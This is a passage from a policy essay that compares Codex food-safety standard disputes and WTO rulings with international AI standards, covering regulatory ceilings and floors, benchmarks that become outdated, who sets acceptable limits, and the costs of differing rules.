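| 1995 | Five growth hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 | Adopted |
| 2012 | Ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 | Adopted |
| 2023 | Zilpaterol | 88 | 49 | 11 | Adopted |

Ractopamine makes pigs and cattle leaner. Meat-exporting countries had sought a Codex limit for years because it would help them challenge importers that banned the drug, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. This time the EU asked for the secret ballot. The delegates voted 92 to 41 for secrecy, 68 to 64 to proceed and 69 to 67 to adopt the limit, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). The United States welcomed the result but said that voting should be a rare exception to consensus. The EU's agriculture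 ministers deplored the decision and stressed that their own ban stood (Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine*, 2012).

In 2023 the United Kingdom proposed a footnote to the limits for another growth promoter, zilpaterol, that might have let countries abstain from accepting them. The United States replied that the footnote was unnecessary because Codex standards were voluntary (USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023)). They are voluntary under Codex's own rules, but exporters wanted such limits so they could use them against countries that had not accepted them.

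These disputes are exceptions. Codex members adopted everything else at the 2023 meeting by consensus, including more than 400 pesticide limits. They split when some countries reject a product no matter how little of it remains in the food.

The people at the meetings changed too. Attendance at the Codex committee on general principles grew from 62 delegates in 1989 to 193 in 2001. The number from diplomatic services or from ministries of trade, finance or foreign affairs rose from at most ten to 41. Veggeland and Borgen call these officials a majority by 2001, but by their own count the share was about a fifth.

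### The price of being stricter

The United States and Canada challenged the EU's hormone ban at the WTO. The panel ruled that a measure "based on" a Codex standard had to give the same level of protection as the standard. In 1998 the Appellate Body overturned this reading, which it thought would turn voluntary recommendations into binding law. It called a government's choice of its own level of protection an "autonomous right" rather than an exception to a general duty.

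The EU still lost, because the food safety agreement requires a government that wants more protection than the standard gives to base its measure on a risk assessment, and the judges found that the EU's assessments did not support a ban. When the EU kept the ban, arbitrators put the annual harm to American exports at $116.8 million, and the United States imposed 100% duties on European goods worth that amount (USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*). In 2009 the two sides agreed that the EU would admit more hormone-free beef without duty and the United States would shorten its list of penalised goods. The ban was still in force in January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017).

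The EU could bear the duties and keep its ban, but a poorer exporter might have given in. Some governments change their rules without a dispute. Taiwan previewed limits for ractopamine in beef about six weeks after the 2012 vote (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*). The United States had pressed Taiwan over beef for years, so the vote was at most one cause, but it gave Taiwan's government an international decision to cite.

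### A ceiling or a floor for AI

AI regulators would have more freedom than the EU had over beef. The TBT Agreement does not make stricter protection conditional on a risk assessment, and its preamble recognises that a country may protect health and safety "at the levels it considers appropriate", as long as the measures are not discriminatory or disguised protectionism. Suppose SC 42 one day let scanning software miss up to 5% of tumours, and a country allowed only 3%. The country would argue that the 5% limit cannot achieve the protection it has chosen, and under the sardines ruling the complainant would have to prove otherwise.

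The standard would therefore be neither a strict ceiling nor a floor. A country that let software miss 10% of tumours would also have departed from the standard, but other governments would have little reason to complain, because lax rules do not keep exports out, and patients cannot bring WTO cases. Trade rules thus put pressure on governments that ask for more than the standard and almost none on those that ask for less. A standard can still raise protection in a country that had no rule by giving its officials a text to adopt, but they would adopt it for convenience, not because of trade law.

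For now, SC 42's main standards contain no limits that could act as a ceiling. Bans are more open to challenge. The EU's AI Act forbids most software that infers employees' emotions at work. If ISO published requirements for such software, its makers could argue, as the beef exporters did, that an international standard treats the product as acceptable under certain conditions. A document that only explained how to measure the software's accuracy would give them a weaker argument, because it would imply nothing about whether anyone should use the software. Governments that ban a practice therefore have a reason to watch committees they might otherwise ignore, as Norway and Switzerland perhaps learned in 1995.

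### Tests that wear out

An ordinary ISO or IEC standards project may take up to 36 months, and SC 42's overview of AI testing took longer. Tests of the strongest models can stop being useful much sooner.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a game with many wasted actions earns little. When the test appeared in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to the programmer Simon Willison. An ISO project started on the day of the test's release could run until March 2029. Even the new adoption process, which includes 16 weeks of ballots, would have produced a standard only about two months before Astra's result.

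In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems it had helped to select about eighteen months earlier. Its staff had audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions (OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the full set. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for many of the remaining failures. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI competes on such scores and has an interest in which ones people trust, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*).

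The usual reply is that a standard should specify how to test, not which tests to use. This works for simple measurements. ISO/IEC TS 4213 was published in 2022, and its methods for counting a classifier's errors are still current. The Network's guide likewise explains how to recognize a benchmark that is no longer useful, but doesn't recommend a particular one.

Methods for testing language models become outdated too, though. Astra scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. On ARC Prize's default setup it scored 62.7%. If a committee had standardised the default in March, regulators would have understated Astra's ability by 37 points in September. This would do little harm in comparing models on equal terms, but it would be a serious error in testing whether a model can help to build a weapon, where the regulator needs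 to know the most the model can do. Reading transcripts, another standard practice, may also become harder. Astra kept track of the games in its own compact notation, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes.

A standard that names no tests is also less useful to regulators, because two laboratories could both follow it, choose different questions and report scores that nobody can compare. That would defeat much of the purpose of recognition. One compromise would be a stable standard with a separate list of approved tests that a smaller group updates every few months. ISO already handles currency codes this way, since currencies change more often than ISO revises its standard. Choosing tests would be more contentious than adding currencies, though, because a test can favour one company's model. If the group were closed, the list might also fail the WTO's requirement of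 openness at every stage.

A careful regulator could reject an outdated standard as ineffective under Article 2.4, because a test that every model passes cannot separate safe models from unsafe ones. The greater danger is a government that does not check whether the standard still works. It could write the old pass mark into its law, claim the presumption in Article 2.5 and assure the public that the models on sale had met the international standard. Replacing the standard might also be slow. Veggeland and Borgen compare Codex decisions to a latch, because members who have reached a hard compromise are reluctant to reopen it.

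### Who decides what harm is acceptable

Unlike ISO and the IEC, Codex separates scientific assessment from the vote on a standard. Independent scientists estimate how much of a drug people can safely eat, and governments then vote on the limit. This separation does not prevent conflict, but it shows what the conflict is about. In 2023 the Commission reconfirmed that the scientific assessment of zilpaterol was a robust basis for limits, and 49 countries still voted against them. They did not want the drug in their food supply, for reasons that laboratory evidence could not resolve.

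WTO judges have not tried to draw a firm line between scientific questions and value judgements. In the hormones case, the panel treated risk assessment as a scientific exercise and left social value judgements to a separate stage of "risk management". The Appellate Body replied that the food safety agreement never uses that term.

In SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21, experts settle scientific questions and questions of judgement in the same documents. Their employers usually pay for their time and travel, which helps explain why so many of them are company staff. Who attends affects which issues are raised as well as how votes go. WITNESS tests deepfake detection tools on the compressed, repeatedly shared videos that journalists and human rights workers receive, and finds that tools which do well in controlled tests fail on these videos. Whether a standard test includes such videos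 determines whose videos the tools will work on, but it looks like a technical detail, and an engineer from a software company might never think to raise it.

Codex also has trouble with funding. In 1991 its members discussed letting its parent agencies, the FAO and the WHO, help pay for poorer countries to take part. Some delegations objected because of accountability, and a number of countries preferred to allow only money from outside the agencies' regular budgets. In 2012 the United States and the EU raised the possibility of funding Codex's scientific advisers partly from non-government sources, subject to rules protecting their independence. Giving every country a seat also does not keep industry out. Some non-government organisations take part in more committees, or send more delegates to certain ones, than most governments do.

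One response to the legitimacy complaint is that technical committees should set no limits. Most AI standards already set none, but someone still has to decide how many suitable applicants a hiring tool may reject. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the company decides, and the people it rejects have even less say than they would in a committee. Governments are better suited to set the limit because voters can remove them, while engineers are well placed to specify how to count the errors. But small countries would have trouble choosing limits for dozens of AI products and might copy those of a larger market. For them, an international limit that they had helped negotiate, even one that passed by two votes, could be more democratic.

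### What different rules cost

The case for recognition rests largely on savings for exporters. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite datasets of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and more than 200 American state and federal AI laws and regulations. They argue that firms no longer know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Google's charitable arm paid for the work, and Google would gain from simpler rules. The totals are also a poor measure of cost, because many of these documents overlap and few firms need more than a handful.

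Vendors of hiring software face different rules in different jurisdictions. New York City forbids employers to use such a tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. A law Colorado adopted in 2024 requires "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. The EU requires a risk management system and a conformity assessment. All three aim to prevent unfair hiring, but the evidence a vendor prepares for one will not fully satisfy another.

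How much a shared standard would save depends on what each government accepts. Suppose a test of tumour-finding software costs €50,000 and ten countries require it. If they use ten different methods, the developer pays €500,000 and must prepare separately for each test. If they share a method but each still runs its own test, preparation gets cheaper but the fees stay the same. The bill falls to €50,000 only if all ten accept one result. That saving of €450,000 is more than a fifth of annual sales for a firm that sells €2 million a year, and about 0.2% for one that sells €200 million. Small firms would therefore benefit most relative to their sales, although they have the fewest people on standards committees.

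The measured cost of the hormone dispute is $116.8 million a year in lost American exports, which leaves out whatever the ban was worth to Europeans who wanted it. A shared standard did not settle the dispute. Codex adopted its limits in 1995, and the two sides were still in dispute more than twenty years later. The 2009 agreement did help exporters, because it accepted that Europeans would not buy hormone-treated beef and gave better access to producers who raised cattle without hormones. Keeping a second version of a program costs less than keeping a second herd, so AI developers may likewise do better by making a separate version for a strict market than by waiting for that market to relax its rules.

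Differences between rules have some value. Faveri and colleagues note that copying an existing rule is simpler but entrenches it, while a new rule can improve on the old one. New York's audits, for instance, may teach other cities whether annual checks catch biased software. Repeated testing can also reveal errors. In 2024 three institutes traced a low mathematics score to faults in Singapore's test software because all of them had run the same test. Had the other two relied on Singapore's result, all three countries would have accepted the wrong score.
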